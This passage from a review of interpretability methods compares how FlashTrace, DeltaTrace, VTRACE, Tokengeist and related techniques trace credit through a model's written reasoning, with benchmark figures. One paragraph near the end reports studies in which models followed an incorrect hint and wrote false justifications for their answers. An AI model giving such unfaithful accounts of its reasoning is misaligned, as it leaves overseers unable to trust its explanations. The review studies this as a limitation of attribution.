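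Deletion tests do not have this bias, and propagation did better on them in all 120 comparisons, across arithmetic, fact listing and multi-step questions. The size of the gain varied a lot. On multi-step questions with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, propagation reduced the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) from 0.305 to 0.230 for removal scores, but only from 0.383 to 0.369 for integrated gradients multiplied by attention.

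Walker and Ewetz also varied the normalisation on 100 of these questions. With removal scores, the area (lower is better) was 0.241 without propagation, 0.186 with the full method and 0.212 when they clipped negative scores but did not rescale the rows. They conclude that relaxing either rule makes the results worse, but for attention times integrated gradients, the version without rescaling was slightly better than the full method (0.346 against 0.351). On a 14-billion-parameter model, propagating clipped removal scores without rescaling was slightly worse by this measure than not propagating.

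### FlashTrace

Filling in the whole table is slow for long texts. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method, FlashTrace. The paper first measures how much credit goes to written reasoning, by applying AttnLRP to a retrieval task that Qwen 3 8B solved both with and without it. With longer reasoning, the generated tokens' share of the credit rose from about 80 percent to over 90 percent, and the share of key input tokens among the top-scoring 10 percent fell from 26 percent to below 10 percent.

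FlashTrace treats the whole answer as one target and scores each earlier token by how close its contribution comes to the summed vectors of the answer, using the same closeness measure as ALTI. A second pass then takes the reasoning tokens as its target, each weighted by its score from the first pass. If w₀ and w₁ are the input scores from the two passes and ρ₀ is the share of credit that the first pass gave to reasoning, the final scores are

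w₀ + ρ₀ w₁

Further passes add terms in the same way. Each pass takes little compute because a token's value vector is the same for every position that attends to it, so the method can add up the attention weights first and process the vector once. For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for Information Flow Routes (IFR), a related method without recursion.

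Pan and colleagues used only one extra pass in all their experiments. In the example with one reasoning token, this gives the same 0.2 and 0.8 as CAGE. If the answer depended on a second reasoning token that depended on the first, the extra pass would stop at the first, and B would get no attribution from that chain. They also compared FlashTrace with tracing every reasoning token separately. On multi-step questions, separate tracing had a deletion score of 0.116 and FlashTrace 0.128 (lower is better), but FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds instead of 11.2.

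The comparison with IFR comes closest to a test of the recursion, and its results are mixed. FlashTrace had the better deletion score on 12 of 13 tasks, often by a small margin, such as 0.348 against 0.354 on mathematics problems. On a variant that also checks whether the size of the scores matches the fall in probability, it did better on only 7 of 13. These tests measure the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer, so a method can score well by finding tokens that shaped the reasoning, even if the answer did not depend on them.

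A later comparison, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), weakens the case further. It measured how much of the marked evidence each method ranked near the top. On tasks that require following a chain of variable assignments, IFR found 79.4 percent of the evidence and FlashTrace with three extra passes found 76.6 percent. On 48 multi-step questions, IFR found all the supporting facts in 85.4 percent of cases and FlashTrace in 75.0 percent, a difference of five questions. The original study had found a large advantage for FlashTrace on the variable tasks. With two assignments to follow, IFR recovered 13.6 percent of the evidence in that study and FlashTrace 69.8 percent. In *DeltaTrace*, IFR recovered 81.2 percent and FlashTrace 72.4 percent. *DeltaTrace* ranked only tokens in the body of the passage, which may explain part of IFR's rise.

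DeltaTrace, their own method, avoids recursion by explaining the sum of the log probabilities of all the written tokens, reasoning included. It measures how far this sum falls when a neutral marker replaces the input tokens, then divides the fall among those tokens, using the slopes between the two runs in place of derivatives. In the example, B would get credit because the reasoning token becomes less likely without it. DeltaTrace found 87.8 percent of the evidence on the variable tasks and had a better deletion score than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks. But because it explains the response as a whole, a fact that the model discusses at length and then sets aside can outrank the fact that decided the answer.

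### Reasoning about images

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, adapt the idea to models that reason in words about an image. Their method, VTRACE, scores the direct contribution W of each token to each later one and adds up all the paths between them:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

This has the same form as CAGE's total, but VTRACE divides the whole matrix by its largest entry instead of rescaling each row. The constant γ sets the weight given to longer paths. In one photograph, an officer's cap was important for the answer but ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct attribution. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and summing all paths raised it to 2nd, because many weak paths ran through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

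Image patches also tend to score lower than words. VTRACE therefore masks the image, the text, and both together, then uses Shapley values to divide the total credit between the image and the text.

VTRACE outperformed seven other methods, including FlashTrace, on six visual reasoning benchmarks. Removing only its indirect paths lowered the area under the recovery curve, measured by restoring image and text tokens in order of their scores, from 0.610 to 0.470 (higher is better). It also worsened the deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273. Removing only the balancing of image and text changed the two scores much less, to 0.602 and 0.200. Indirect paths clearly matter for VTRACE, but without them its recovery score is below IFR's average of about 0.54. Its direct scores are therefore weak on their own, and the comparison may overstate what recursion would add to a stronger base method.

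### Tracing through a conversation

Software agents add another kind of intermediate text, because they call tools, read the results and restate them over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline assistant that tells a customer their travel insurance will cover a full refund. Single-step attribution points to the preceding message, which confirms the cancellation but does not mention insurance. The claim rests on an earlier assessment that combined the customer's health reason for cancelling with an insurance record the agent had looked up.

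Tokengeist starts from a claim and uses a base method to find the earlier turns that most influenced it, up to a maximum of three. If the user or the system wrote a turn, the trace ends there. If the assistant wrote it, the method repeats the search from that turn. A tool result leads to the assistant turn that called the tool. The final graph keeps only links that score at least 85 percent as high as the strongest link from the same turn.

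The researchers built a benchmark of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, each with a reference graph of its sources. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on the harder of the benchmark's two parts. Source recall is the percentage of original sources found. Link accuracy is an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of true links found.

| Base method | Source recall, one step | Source recall, recursive | Link accuracy, one step | Link accuracy, recursive |
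|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 16.0 | 88.5 | 20.6 | 55.0 |
| AT2 | 23.3 | 89.3 | 19.1 | 62.8 |
| Text similarity (mean over four models) | 39.8 | 76.5 | 10.3 | 14.7 |

A one-step method can only return links to the claim itself, so it cannot find the links between earlier turns, which partly explains its low link accuracy. To control for this, Tang and colleagues gave the one-step methods the fixed link from tool results to tool calls. This produced a third to a half of the gain in link accuracy that recursion did, but it raised source recall by at most 4 points, compared with 33 to 71 points for recursion. They also ran recursion with ContextCite as the base instead of attention, and link accuracy was nearly the same, so the gain does not depend on attention weights.

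In the text similarity row, recursion finds most of the sources even though similarity uses nothing from inside the model. A method can therefore reach high source recall by following related text, without identifying what the model used. The reference graphs have the same limitation, since language models produced them from the transcripts and people checked only a sample. In this part of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, and the attention came from other models that read them afterwards. Recursion also helped when models traced conversations they had written themselves, although those tests covered fewer claims.

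### What propagated scores assume

Multiplying influence along a chain assumes that each step passes on the influence of its sources in fixed proportions. Suppose one prompt sentence gives Anna's age and another her city, and the model writes "Anna is 30 and lives in Oslo." Each prompt sentence supplies half of the written one. If the model then answers only "Oslo", a graph of sentences still gives half the credit to the sentence about her age. The problem is smaller in graphs of single tokens and larger in graphs of whole turns. After its first step, Tokengeist explains everything in a turn, not just the part the claim relied on.

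A propagated score of 0.8 also does not predict what the model would output without the token. The model might write different reasoning and reach the same answer. The deletion tests of CAGE, FlashTrace, DeltaTrace and VTRACE all score the original text after removing input tokens, so they do not check whether the model would still reach that answer.

The other assumption is that the text the model wrote contains the information it used. But the model may get a colour in its answer from the hidden vector at a full stop in its reasoning, as in the earlier example where a full stop stored the word "blue". A table built from attention weights then attributes the answer to the full stop, and propagation traces what led the model to write a full stop, which has nothing to do with the colour. FlashTrace could handle this case better, because its second pass explains the hidden vectors at the reasoning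 positions rather than the choice of words. Removal scores also help, since deleting the colour from the prompt deletes the stored copy too.

Written reasoning can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which models followed an incorrect hint and wrote elaborate false justifications for their answers. Other work they cite found that larger models may rely less on their stated reasoning than smaller ones, but that reasoning may be more faithful on harder tasks. An attribution graph can still reveal a hidden hint if the direct scores detect the hint's effect on the answer or the justification, but it cannot make the justification evidence of how the model decided.

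### Text without a fixed order

Diffusion language models start from a masked text and fill it in over many steps, not from left to right, so there is no single chain of earlier and later tokens to follow. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) applies integrated gradients separately at each layer and step, comparing the model's state with and without the prompt. In a test on multi-step logic puzzles, support for the correct answer was concentrated on the facts that led to it, but this concentration weakened over the steps. The method holds the tokens already filled in fixed at each step, so it does not trace how the prompt influenced the model's earlier choices of tokens.
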